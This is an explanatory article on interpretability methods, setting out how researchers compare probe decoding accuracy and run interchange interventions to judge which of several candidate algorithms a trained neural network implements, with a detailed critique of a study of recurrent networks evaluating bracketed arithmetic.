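# Comparing decoding accuracy to tell which algorithm a neural network implements

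## What does it mean for a network to implement one algorithm and not another?

Comparing decoding accuracy is an interpretability method for working out which algorithm a trained neural network runs. A researcher writes down two or more algorithms that would all produce the network's answers, lists the quantities each one computes along the way, and tries to decode those quantities from the network's internal activity. If the researcher can decode one algorithm's quantities more accurately than the others', they conclude that the network runs that algorithm, or something close to it.

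### Same answers, different steps

Two procedures can add three numbers x, y and z in different orders. A left-first procedure adds x and y, then adds z. A right-first procedure adds y and z, then adds x. On the input (1, 2, 3), the intermediate result is 3 for the left-first procedure and 5 for the right-first procedure, and both return 6. Because (x+y)+z always equals x+(y+z), the two procedures return the same answer on every input, so no test set can distinguish them by their answers.

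In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, until it summed three numbers between 1 and 10 without error. They still had to find out which pair it added first, if it added a pair first at all. They note that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, since one can always add useless steps. Concluding that a network implements one algorithm therefore rules out only the specific alternatives that somebody thought to write down. Some alternatives look nothing like a calculation. For example, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a stored table of move sequences.

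The usual vocabulary for this comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 proposed three levels for describing anything that processes information. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply them to language models. The computational level covers what problem the system solves, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps by which it solves the problem, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. The order in which items reach the till makes no difference to the bill, which is a fact about the problem (addition), and it is also why nobody can recover the order from the bill. Left-first and right-first addition are the same thing at Marr's computational level and different things at his algorithmic level. (The word "implementation" causes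 some confusion here. For Marr it names the hardware level, while "the network implements this algorithm" describes how the hardware and the algorithm are related.)

A prose recipe is too loose for a measurement, so researchers write algorithms in a stricter form. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a set of variables, each with its possible values, and one rule per variable that gives its value from the values of others. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, sort the variables into inputs, outputs and the inner ones between them. Those inner ones are the intermediate variables, and they are what tells two algorithms for the same task apart:

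- Left-first: P = x + y, then output = P + z.
- Right-first: P = y + z, then output = x + P.

The two versions of P are equal whenever x equals z. With numbers from 1 to 10, that happens on 100 of the 1,000 possible inputs. On the other 900, the network should hold a different intermediate value depending on which algorithm it implements.

### Hidden states

A network has hidden states, which are the vectors of activations it holds at one layer or time step, but no part of it is labelled P.

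A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a single vector, the hidden state, at each step. In the simplest design the update is hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b), where xₜ is the current symbol written as a vector, hₜ is the new hidden state and hₜ₋₁ is the previous one. Training sets the numbers in W, U and b, and tanh maps each entry of the result to a value between −1 and 1.

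A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes all positions of its input together through a stack of layers, so it has one hidden state for every layer and position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how each layer adds to the vector it receives. The new hidden state is the old one, plus the output of an attention step that brings in information from other positions, plus the output of a small feedforward network that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and an input such as "3+5+2=" takes up six positions, so one sum produces 72 hidden states of 768 numbers each.

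A network's design limits what its hidden states can contain. In GPT-2 small, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the hidden states at y can contain x+y but not y+z. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that this is probably why the left-first description fitted their network better than the other two orders. The same limit applies to a recurrent network that has read x and y but not yet z.

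### Probes and their scores

No single number in a hidden state has to stand for anything, because a network can spread a quantity over many of them. To read a quantity out, researchers train a second, much smaller model called a probe, or diagnostic classifier. The procedure, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, formalises, goes like this:

1. Freeze the trained network, so that nothing in it changes from here on.
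2. Run it on many inputs and store the hidden states.
3. Work through the candidate algorithm on the same inputs and write down the value of its intermediate variable each time. These values are the probe's target.
4. Fit the probe to predict the target from the hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant.
5. Score its predictions on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

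The last step matters because a probe with hundreds of weights can match its training examples even when the hidden states contain nothing relevant. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, make the same point about brain recordings, which neuroscientists decoded in the same way, and add a stricter requirement. A decoder can learn to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog even from retinal signals, since any two pictures produce different signals there. To show whether the recorded region separates cats from dogs, the decoder must be tested on new cats and new dogs.

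Researchers often keep the probe linear so that it reads a quantity out instead of computing it. This only partly works, because if a hidden state stores x and y separately, each in a form that a linear probe can read, a linear probe can also compute x+y by adding the two sets of weights. A linear probe can also miss information that is present: *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that it may fail when the information is in some other format.

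Three scores are in common use. When the target is a category, such as whether the next number should count as plus or minus, the score is the percentage of unseen cases the probe gets right. A score of 93% means little without a comparison. If 90% of the cases are "plus", a probe that ignores the hidden state and always answers "plus" gets 90%.

For numerical targets, the correlation r measures how closely the predictions rise and fall in a straight line with the true values. It runs from −1 to 1. R², the share of variance explained, is stricter. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared distances of the true values from their own mean. A perfect probe gets 1, a probe that always predicts the mean gets 0, and a worse probe goes below 0. Suppose the true values are 2, 4 and 6:

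| Predictions | r | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | −0.75 |
| 2, 6, 4 | 0.5 | 0 |

Something similar to the third row happens in practice, though the row looks contrived. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports results from small transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, with probes fitted for nesting depth, the number of brackets open at a given point. On strings unlike the training strings, r stayed positive while R² turned negative, meaning the probes still put the depths in roughly the right order but got the values badly wrong.

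### Decoded, used, implemented

A high score can support claims of very different strength, and much of the disagreement about probing comes from sliding between them.

1. A probe can decode the variable from the hidden states.
2. The network uses the variable, so its output depends on the part of the hidden state that carries it.
3. The network implements the whole algorithm: it holds every intermediate variable, computes each one from the right ingredients, and gives each one the effect that the algorithm's rules lay down.

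Probing directly tests only the claim about decoding. Testing the other two requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing a hidden state to see how the output changes. An interchange intervention replaces part of a hidden state with the value that part takes on a different input, then compares the output with what the candidate algorithm gives after the matching swap. Suppose the network is adding (1, 2, 3), and the experimenter replaces the part thought to hold x+y with its value from (4, 5, 9). The output should be 4+5+3 = 12 if the network uses the left-first algorithm, but 1+5+9 = 15 if that part holds y+z instead.

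A probe can decode a variable that the network doesn't use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a tiny network whose three hidden units hold x+y, x+y+z and z, and whose output copies the second unit. A probe decodes x+y perfectly, yet overwriting the unit that holds it doesn't change the output. If the three inputs are independent and come from the same range, a linear probe for y+z on this network can reach an R² of at most 0.75, against 1 for x+y. Comparing decoding accuracy would therefore clearly favor the algorithm that adds x and y first over the one that adds y and z first, but the network adds all three numbers in one step.

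Trained networks show the same gap, though less cleanly. In the harder versions of the bracket task, probes predicted nesting depth with r = 0.67, but when Sharma and colleagues erased the directions that carried depth, the networks closed brackets as accurately as before. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about 1.4. So the networks seem to find the opener directly, without counting depth. However, other interventions in the same study indicate that depth and distance information helps steer that attention link, so "decodable but unused" is too simple a description even here.

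A network can also use an algorithm's intermediate value without implementing that algorithm. For example, a network could compute both x+y and y+z, then output the average of (x+y)+z and x+(y+z). Its answers would always be right. If we replaced its value for x+y with the 9 from (4, 5, 9) while it was adding (1, 2, 3), its output would change from 6 to 9. This change shows that the network uses x+y, but it doesn't implement left-first addition, which would output 12 after the same replacement.

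*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the input side of a variable in an algorithm, meaning which value it takes for each input, from its output side, meaning what that value does to the answer. A probe checks only the input side. On the account that Geiger, Harding and Icard defend, a network implements an algorithm when interventions on the network and the matching interventions on the algorithm always have matching results. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory behind this account, notes that looking at a trained network's weights gives no insight into whether the match holds. Researchers have to run the interventions to find out. *Parasite Features* argues that such a match is necessary but not sufficient for the network to implement the algorithm.

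### The inference, premise by premise

The reasoning that the rest of the discussion examines goes back to Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, who compared two strategies for nested arithmetic in this way. Their starting idea was that if a network computes or keeps track of some information, one should be able to extract that information from its hidden states. They took high accuracy as a sign that the network computes the variable, and low accuracy as a sign that the hidden states do not represent it. Written out for two candidate algorithms A and B, the argument needs five premises:

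1. A and B both give the network's answers, and their intermediate variables differ on enough inputs for a probe to tell them apart.
2. Probes predict A's variables from the hidden states more accurately than B's.
3. The difference in scores reflects what the network computed. It does not come from the raw inputs, from the probe's own fitting, or from one target being easier to predict than the other.
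4. When a network runs an algorithm, a probe can read that algorithm's intermediate variables at least as well as a rival's.
5. The network runs either A or B, and the same one on every input.

Conclusion: the network implements A.

The conclusion follows if all five premises hold. If the network ran B, then B's variables should have scored at least as well as A's, and they did not. But the experimenter gets only premise 2 from the probe results. Premises 1 and 3 depend on the choice of inputs and on control experiments. Premise 4 is an assumption about how networks store what they compute, and it fails if a network stores a variable it uses in a format the probe cannot read, while a rival algorithm's variable happens to be easy to read. Premise 5 fails for the three-unit network because adding everything at once was not one of the candidate algorithms.

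## How does the comparison work, and what did its first use find?

Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016) first used the method on networks that had learned to work out bracketed sums. They presented the study, *Diagnostic Classifiers*, at a workshop, and Hupkes and colleagues extended it into the journal article that the five premises above come from. The two versions report the same main scores but give different interpretations of one result.

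### The task and the network

The expressions contain whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus signs, minus signs and brackets. Every operation has its own pair of brackets, so (10 − (5 + 3)) equals 2, while ((10 − 5) + 3) equals 8. The network reads an expression one word at a time, and each number, operator or bracket counts as a word. An expression with nine numbers has eight operators and 16 brackets, for a total of 33 words.

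The researchers chose arithmetic because they can specify exactly which number an algorithm should be holding at any point in a calculation. With English, it is hard to say what the correct intermediate result would be halfway through a sentence.

Expressions also differ in shape. In a left-branching expression such as (((2 + 3) − 4) + 1), the opening brackets all come at the start, and a reader can finish each operation before reaching the next number. In a right-branching expression such as (2 + (3 − (4 + 1))), the closing brackets all come at the end, and a reader can't finish any operation until the last number. Most long expressions mix the two.

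The network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network that can choose how much of its old hidden state to keep. Its update is

hₜ = zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ⊙ h̃ₜ

Here h̃ₜ is a proposed new state that the network computes from the current word and the old state, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. At every word, the network also computes a new gate zₜ, which contains one number between 0 and 1 for each unit. A unit keeps its old value when its gate is near 1 and takes the proposed value when its gate is near 0. The hidden state in this study had only 15 units.

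The training set contained 3,000 expressions of each of five lengths (one, two, four, five and seven numbers). The researchers kept lengths three, six, eight and nine for testing. After the last word, a linear output layer predicted the value of the whole expression from the final hidden state, and training reduced the squared error of that prediction. Training did not reward the network for holding any particular intermediate result, so the network could compute the answer in any way.

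Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 GRUs with different starting weights and different samples of training expressions, then probed the most accurate one. Its answers were close to the true values but not exact, and the error grew slowly with expression length. They also trained 20 networks with the simpler update described earlier, which did much worse. Three failed even on expressions with three numbers.

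### Two ways to work out the sum

The recursive algorithm works out each bracket separately, as people learn to do at school. It keeps the result of the bracket it is currently in, and a mode (plus or minus) that determines what happens to the next number. It puts unfinished work on a stack, which is a list from which it always takes back the most recent item first. It starts with a result of 0 and the mode plus, and then follows these rules:

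- Opening bracket: put the current result and mode on the stack, then reset the result to 0 and the mode to plus.
- Number: add it to the result or subtract it, depending on the mode.
- Plus or minus: set the mode to that operator.
- Closing bracket: take the latest result and mode off the stack, and add the finished bracket to that result or subtract it, depending on that mode.

(The 2016 paper leaves out the step that resets the mode to plus. Anybody who follows its printed version will get 4 for (5 − (2 + 3)). The later versions include the step.)

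The cumulative algorithm never works out a bracket separately. It keeps a running total of the whole expression so far, and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. It also starts with 0 and plus:

- Opening bracket: put a copy of the mode on the stack.
- Number: add it to the running total or subtract it, depending on the mode.
- Plus: do nothing.
- Minus: switch the mode to its opposite.
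- Closing bracket: take the latest mode off the stack and make it the current mode.

This works because one can always remove the brackets from a sum by changing some of the signs. For example, 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) equals 5 − 2 + 3 − 7. A number keeps its sign if it falls within the scope of an even number of minuses (where the scope of a minus is everything on its right-hand side, up to the end of its bracket), and changes sign if that number is odd. If kᵢ is the number of minuses whose scope includes the number xᵢ, then the running total after n numbers is

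(−1)^k₁ · x₁ + (−1)^k₂ · x₂ + … + (−1)^kₙ · xₙ

and the mode is the sign that the next number will get. The algorithm needs its stack of modes because an earlier minus can affect a much later number. In (8 − ((5 − 7) − 2)) the 2 counts as +2, while in (8 + ((5 − 7) − 2)) it counts as −2, and the only difference is the operator after the 8.

*Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* (Hupkes, 2020) works through (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) with both algorithms. The table shows what each algorithm holds after every word, with the latest stored result first.

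| Word | Recursive: current result | Recursive: stored results | Cumulative: running total | Cumulative: mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | + |
| − | 5 | 0 | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 5, 0 | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 0, 5, 0 | 5 | − |
| 2 | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | − |
| − | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | + |
| 3 | −1 | 0, 5, 0 | 6 | + |
| ) | −1 | 5, 0 | 6 | − |
| + | −1 | 5, 0 | 6 | − |
| 7 | 6 | 5, 0 | −1 | − |
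| ) | −1 | 0 | −1 | − |
| ) | −1 | none | −1 | + |

After the word "3", the recursive algorithm holds −1 (2 − 3), while the cumulative algorithm holds 6 (5 − 2 + 3). Both end on −1, the value of the full expression.

The two algorithms also need different amounts of memory. In a right-branching expression with nine numbers, the recursive algorithm has to keep seven of them on its stack when it enters the last bracket. The cumulative algorithm only ever has to keep one number, along with its modes. Because the network's hidden state has 15 units, the cumulative algorithm is the more plausible candidate before anyone fits a probe, but this is not evidence about what the network learned.

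### From the table to a probe

Each column of the table can serve as a target for a probe. The GRU has one hidden state after each of the example's 13 words, and the "running total" column gives the number a probe should predict from each state. Because the GRU has 15 units, a linear probe has 15 weights and a constant, and the same 16 numbers have to work after every word of every expression. This makes the test fairly demanding, since the probe can't use one formula after a number and another after a bracket.

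Veldhoen and colleagues fitted one probe each for the cumulative algorithm's running total, the recursive algorithm's current result, and the cumulative algorithm's mode. They didn't fit a probe for the results on the recursive algorithm's stack, even though those results most clearly set that algorithm apart. While the network reads "2 − 3" in the example, the recursive algorithm has to keep the 5 stored separately, whereas the cumulative algorithm has already merged it into the total.

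Linear probes are usually chosen because a probe should read a quantity out, not compute it. Hupkes and colleagues add a reason specific to this network. Its output layer is linear and connects directly to the hidden state, so it is reasonable to expect the hidden state to contain whatever the network has computed in a linear form. They don't apply this argument to the gates, whose values affect the network only after a multiplication and a nonlinear step. A probe for the gates might need to be nonlinear, and could then pick up features that the network never uses.

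Before fitting any probes, the researchers plotted the activity of the 15 units while the network read a few expressions. Two units changed sharply whenever the cumulative mode switched from plus to minus, but one of them had almost no weight in the output layer. Another unit seemed to respond to minus signs, among other things. The researchers found these plots suggestive but hard to draw firm conclusions from. The approach also misses any quantity that the network spreads over many units.

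### The scores

The main comparison used 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, longer than any in the training set. The correlation between the probe's predictions and the true values was r = 0.95 for the cumulative running total and r = 0.52 for the recursive result. After the best straight-line rescaling, the predictions therefore account for about 90% of the variance in the running total but only about 27% of the variance in the recursive result (the squares of the correlations).

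A correlation can hide errors of scale, as the earlier example with 2, 4 and 6 showed. But the researchers also measured the mean squared error, which does count them, and the running total did better on that measure too.

The probe for the mode was right 98% to 100% of the time on expressions with up to five numbers, and 93% of the time on expressions with nine. If accuracy is counted per word, the probe gets the mode wrong at about two of the 33 words in a nine-number expression.

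The mode scores are harder to interpret than the correlations because there is no rival score to compare them with. In a short conference version of the article, Hupkes and colleagues write that the mode plays no role in the recursive strategy. This is true of the cumulative algorithm's mode, but the recursive algorithm has its own mode, which often differs. When the word "3" arrives in the example, the recursive mode is minus (the algorithm is about to subtract 3 from 2) and the cumulative mode is plus. A probe for the recursive mode, which also has only two possible values, would therefore have been a natural second comparison. The researchers also don't say how often the cumulative mode is plus, so we don't know what a probe would score by always giving the more common answer.

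Even if a network followed the cumulative algorithm perfectly, a probe could partly predict the recursive result, because the two targets often agree (at five of the 13 words in the example). This could explain why the score for the recursive result, 0.52, is far from zero.

### Where the cumulative algorithm fits badly

The cumulative probes did very well on left-branching expressions and poorly on right-branching ones. This is a problem for the cumulative account. Left-branching expressions can't distinguish the two algorithms, because both hold the same number after every word, and the fit is worst on a type of expression where the algorithms differ. The overall score of 0.95 doesn't depend on left-branching expressions alone, since the 5,000 test expressions had many shapes.

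The 2016 and 2018 versions interpret this result in opposite ways. Veldhoen and colleagues found it consistent with the idea that a network has trouble using a large stack, because it can process left-branching expressions locally but not right-branching ones. Hupkes and colleagues called the same result inconsistent with the cumulative algorithm.

The later reading seems right to me as a matter of how the algorithm works.

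In a right-branching expression, every closing bracket comes after the last number, so the running total is final before the algorithm takes any mode off its stack. In a left-branching expression, each closing bracket restores a mode that the next number depends on. If the network ran the cumulative algorithm with an unreliable stack, it should have had trouble with left-branching expressions. Trouble with a large stack on right-branching expressions is closer to what we would expect from the recursive algorithm. The GRU's answers were also much worse on right-branching expressions.

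The fit was also imperfect on very short expressions. Veldhoen and colleagues report relatively high errors for the running total on single numbers, even though the total there is just the number itself, and for the mode on expressions with two numbers. They took these errors as a sign that the network departs from the algorithm at least at some points.

The values that the probe decoded from the GRU also changed more smoothly than the algorithm's. In the table, the running total jumps at the four numbers and stays the same at the other nine words, which are brackets and operators. The decoded values changed at every word. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that an algorithm that takes in information more gradually would describe the network better.

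Some of this smoothness is expected from the GRU's design. Every word, including brackets, changes the hidden state, and the probe's prediction stays constant only if the changes in the 15 units cancel out under the probe's weights. The curves alone therefore don't show whether the network adds numbers gradually or updates a total promptly while other activity affects the probe's prediction.

### What the researchers concluded

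Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network is unlikely to implement a fully recursive strategy with a stack of intermediate results. They concluded that it follows a strategy that "roughly approximates" the cumulative algorithm but deviates from it in the details. They left the poor fit on right-branching expressions as an open question.

Their wording is less cautious elsewhere in the same article. In the conclusion, they call the network's strategy "very similar" to the cumulative one. In the abstract, they go further and use that strategy to explain why the network does well on new expressions, copes with longer ones, and gets slightly worse as length increases. "Roughly approximates" matches the evidence better.

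Hupkes returned to the open question in 2020, noting that the probes had shown that the network keeps track of the mode, but not how it computes it. She considered that the network might store the mode at every opening bracket, as in the rules above, or only at those that follow a minus. The second method leaves the stack mostly empty on left-branching expressions, which would explain why the network does well on them.

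A network that works in the second way has to track whether it is currently within the scope of a minus, and how many brackets must close before that scope ends. Hupkes fitted probes for both quantities on GRUs and on LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, another gated design), and both quantities were highly decodable. The first quantity differs from the mode because within the scope of two minuses, for instance, the mode is back to plus.

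Hupkes then tested each unit alone by setting the probe's other weights to zero. In the best GRU and the best LSTM, the probe could tell almost perfectly from a single unit whether the current word was within the scope of a minus, even though the full probe had spread its weights over several units. The GRU's gates also represented the two scope quantities more clearly than the mode. She expected this, since the network would use the scope quantities to compute the mode.

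She concluded that the network approximates the cumulative algorithm with a shortcut that uses a stack only when a minus occurs. This is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from the original comparison. She didn't fit a probe for the contents of the fuller stack, so the shortcut's high score can't be compared with a score for the fuller version. The shortcut also explains the easy expressions better than the hard ones. On right-branching expressions, the running total still never depends on anything the network has stored, so it remains unclear why the total is so hard to decode there.

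### Controls that the study does not report

The article gives no baseline scores, such as how well a linear probe could predict the running total from an untrained GRU, from the raw words, or with shuffled targets.

A probe can score well even on an untrained network. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, ran this control on a very similar task, with bracketed sums of the digits 0 to 9 in which only the last digit of each result counts. A probe for the value of the whole expression scored r = 0.01 on an untrained LSTM and 0.97 on one that had learned to evaluate the sums. A probe for bracket depth scored 0.80 on the untrained network and 0.70 on the trained one. Without the control, 0.70 would have looked like a sign that the network had learned to track depth.

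The result for the value is encouraging for the arithmetic study but doesn't carry over directly. Keeping only the last digit makes the value jump around as the numbers change, whereas a running total just adds and subtracts them, and an untrained network may well preserve part of it. A more recent paper, *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026), does report such baselines for an algorithm's intermediate variables, using both raw inputs and untrained networks.

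The article also doesn't report how strongly the two targets correlate with each other, so readers can't judge whether 0.52 is high or low for the losing algorithm. Nor does it test a network known to run the recursive algorithm. Hupkes and colleagues did train a network that has to work recursively, because its connections follow the brackets of each expression, but it has a state for every bracket rather than every word, so the same probes would not fit it without changes.

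Finally, the study includes no interventions, so it doesn't show whether the network uses the running total. The researchers could have tested this by, for example, shifting the hidden state halfway through an expression so that the probe's running total went up by 3, then checking whether the final answer also went up by 3.

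## Could the score come from the rival algorithm's variables?

A probe for the cumulative algorithm's running total might also score high on a network that runs the recursive algorithm. If so, the r of 0.95 for the running total in the arithmetic study would be weak evidence for the cumulative algorithm.

### When a score favors one algorithm

Suppose a researcher has to choose between algorithms A and B. Probability theory gives a rule for how much a set of probe scores should change the odds:

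odds of A over B after seeing the scores = odds before × P(scores if the network runs A) / P(scores if the network runs B)

Statisticians call the fraction on the right the likelihood ratio. If a probe for A's variable scores above 0.9 on 90% of networks that run A and 80% of networks that run B, the ratio is 1.125, and a researcher who started at even odds should raise the probability of A to 53% after seeing such a score. If only 5% of networks that run B score that high, the ratio is 18, and the same score should raise the probability to 95%.

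Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe one way of breaking this rule, which they call the "single-model-significance fallacy". A neuroscientist finds that a model predicts some brain activity better than chance and counts this as evidence for the model without checking how well other models do. Even a bad model can predict better than chance, especially if it has many fitted parameters.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, because they detect correlations, not causes. That seems too strict for a comparison between two named algorithms. If a researcher can work out which scores the rival would produce, and the network's scores are far from them, that is evidence against the rival.

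### The score that correlation alone produces

The simplest case has an exact answer. Rescale A's variable and B's variable so that each has mean 0 and variance 1, and call the correlation between them ρ. Then one can always write

B = ρA + √(1 − ρ²) · E

where E also has mean 0 and variance 1, and is uncorrelated with A. Now suppose the hidden state holds A in a form that a linear probe can read, and nothing related to E. The best a linear probe for B can do is predict ρA. Its error is √(1 − ρ²) · E, which has variance 1 − ρ², so

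R² = 1 − (1 − ρ²) = ρ²

When ρ = 0.9, a probe for B reaches an R² of 0.81 on a network that never computes B. If the score is a correlation instead, it equals ρ, or 0.9.

Probing for both variables helps, since the R² is 1 for A and 0.81 for B. If the hidden state encodes A with some noise, both values shrink by the same factor, so B's R² is still 81% of A's. However, ρ² accounts only for what A reveals about B, and any other information about B in the hidden state will raise B's R². In the three-unit network described earlier, the correlation between x+y and y+z is 0.5, so a probe for y+z would have an R² of 0.25 if the network encoded only x+y. The actual R² is 0.75 because the network also encodes z.

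*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes for a concept often classify accurately while relying heavily on features that correlate with the concept but aren't necessary for it.

### What the two arithmetic algorithms share

On a left-branching expression such as ((5 − 2) − 3), both algorithms hold 5, 3 and 0 after the first, second and third numbers. On (5 − (2 − 3)), the recursive algorithm holds 5, 2 and −1, while the cumulative algorithm holds 5, 3 and 6.

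The recursive algorithm's full memory (its current result plus all stored results and modes) also determines the running total. Hupkes and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from the rules. The running total is the result the recursive algorithm would get if every open bracket closed immediately. After the word "3" in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the recursive algorithm holds −1, with 0, 5 and 0 on its stack and a minus stored with the 5. Closing every bracket gives 0 + (5 − (0 + (−1))) = 6, which is the running total at that word.

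The reverse doesn't work, because the cumulative algorithm's variables don't determine the recursive result. For both of the unfinished expressions `(5 − (2` and `(4 − (1`, the cumulative algorithm holds a running total of 3, the mode minus, and the same stack of modes, but the recursive result is 2 in the first and 1 in the second.

This makes a low recursive score stronger evidence than a high cumulative score. A network running the recursive algorithm has all the values needed to compute the running total, so a flexible enough probe could combine them and get a perfect cumulative score. But such a network must compute the recursive result, so if a probe can't find it, either the network isn't running the recursive algorithm or it stores the result in a format the probe can't read.

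### How sign changes limit a linear probe

A linear probe can't combine separately stored numbers and operators into an accurate running total. For example, in the unfinished expression `(a ± (b`, the operator is plus half the time and minus half the time, so the running total is a + b or a − b. If a network stores a, b and the operator separately, a linear probe has to give b one fixed weight. The correct weight is 1 for plus and −1 for minus, so the best single weight is 0. The probe then recovers only a, which gives an R² of 0.5. In a right-branching expression, each further number adds another term with a sign that varies, and after the ninth number the R² is at most 1/9.

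The same cancellation keeps the two targets from correlating strongly. One can calculate the size of this effect by assuming that all numbers from −10 to 10 are equally likely, that plus and minus are equally likely, and that each bracket splits its numbers between its two sides at a random point. The table lists the resulting values of r over all 33 words of a nine-number expression, next to the measured values. The second row also assumes that the network stores every result and mode separately, each in linear form.

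| What the hidden states hold | Probe for the running total | Probe for the recursive result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the running total | 1 | 0.38 |
| The full recursive memory | at most 0.80 | 1 |
| Trained GRU, as measured | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The GRU is closer to the first row on both measures. Its score of 0.52 is above 0.38, which isn't surprising because a hidden state also retains some information about the latest word, and the recursive result is often just the latest number. The study's mix of expression shapes may also differ from the one assumed here.

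The 0.80 limit is less secure than it looks, because a recursive network could also keep a running total, or attach the final sign to each result before storing it, and then a linear probe could add the results. The low recursive score doesn't have this weakness, so it is still the stronger evidence.

The results on right-branching expressions point the other way. A probe of the full recursive memory would decode the running total with an r of at most 0.51 on these expressions, compared with 1 on left-branching ones. This matches the gap that Hupkes and colleagues found between the two shapes. It would be useful to measure the recursive probe's score on right-branching expressions alone, which should be about 1 for a recursive network that stores its results in linear form and about 0.18 for a network that holds only the running total.

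### Testing on diverging inputs

The most direct remedy is to compare the probes on inputs where the two algorithms' variables clearly differ. The researcher can find these inputs by running both algorithms on a large pool, then report the probes' scores on them separately.

A stricter version also uses the inputs where the algorithms agree. The two targets are identical on left-branching expressions, so a researcher can fit one probe for both algorithms, then apply it to right-branching expressions and check which algorithm's values its predictions match. Because the training data doesn't distinguish the algorithms, a match with only one of them comes from the network's hidden states. If the predictions match neither, the result is harder to interpret, since the network may store the same quantity differently on the two kinds of expression.

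Ordinary data may contain no diverging inputs. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image classifiers on pictures of three handwritten digits. The first digit determined which of the other two to use, and the label indicated whether the selected digit was 5 or more. In the training pictures, large digits were reddish and small ones greenish, so a network could solve the task using either shape or color. Networks trained on up to 60,000 pictures made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But after the researchers recolored or swapped a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape rule's on 26% of the edited pictures, because the networks had learned to use color. When one training digit in ten had a random color, this error fell to 3% as the training set grew.

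The researchers in that study could tell the rival rules apart by looking at the networks' outputs, because the rules give different answers on the edited pictures. The two arithmetic algorithms always give the same final answer, so the researcher has to look inside the network.

Diverging inputs also can't expose a mistake that all the candidates share. Khanzadeh and colleagues built a procedure that repeatedly picks a test on which the remaining candidates disagree, discards the candidates that turn out wrong, and stops when those left agree. They ran it on networks that bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on. When the tests could include changes to that unit, 97% of runs ended with a false guarantee. The procedure never checked the unit's effect, because the candidates all agreed about it. Twenty random tests exposed 69% of these false guarantees, so some random inputs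 are worth adding to the diverging ones.

### Removing what the rival explains

If the targets are correlated on every available input, a researcher can still probe for the part of each target that the other doesn't explain. In the simple case above, this means fitting one probe to B − ρA and another to A − ρB. If the hidden state holds only A, the remainder of B scores 0 and the remainder of A scores 1 − ρ², or 0.19 when ρ is 0.9. Although 0.19 is low, it is the highest score any linear probe could get on this network, because the remainder of A contains some of B, which the network doesn't hold.

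Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a method that leaves the target intact. It has three steps:

1. Fit a probe that receives only a baseline, with zeros in place of the hidden state.
2. Fit a second probe that receives the baseline and the hidden state side by side.
3. Subtract the first probe's performance from the second's.

The difference measures what the hidden state adds to the baseline. Scoring the two separately and subtracting can miss this. Suppose a network's hidden states contain a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous, as "run" is between noun and verb. Most words aren't ambiguous, so the hidden states alone would score worse than the words alone, even though they contain exactly the information the words lack.

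Hewitt and colleagues used a word's context-free representation as the baseline. In ELMo, a 2018 language model, subtracting the baseline's score from each layer's score suggested that part-of-speech information fell from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second. With conditional probing it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20, so half of the apparent loss was information that the word alone already supplied.

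Two algorithms can be compared by using the rival's variables as the baseline, but the result then depends heavily on the type of probe. The recursive algorithm's full memory determines the running total, so a flexible probe could compute the total from that baseline alone. Adding the hidden state would then not improve accuracy, even in a network that runs the cumulative algorithm perfectly. A linear probe avoids this problem because it can't apply the signs needed to compute the total.

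In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual direction of decoding and predict the hidden state from all the candidate variables together. They then leave one variable out and measure how much more of the hidden state's variance goes unexplained. They used this to test whether language and speech models represent grammar, or whether grammatical categories are decodable only because most words belong to just one category. Leaving out either the grammatical features or the word features made the predictions worse, so the models represent some grammar beyond what the words explain.

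For a hidden state that holds only A, with ρ = 0.9, the methods compare as follows:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| R² of an ordinary probe | 1 | 0.81 |
| R² for the part that the other variable doesn't explain | 0.19 | 0 |
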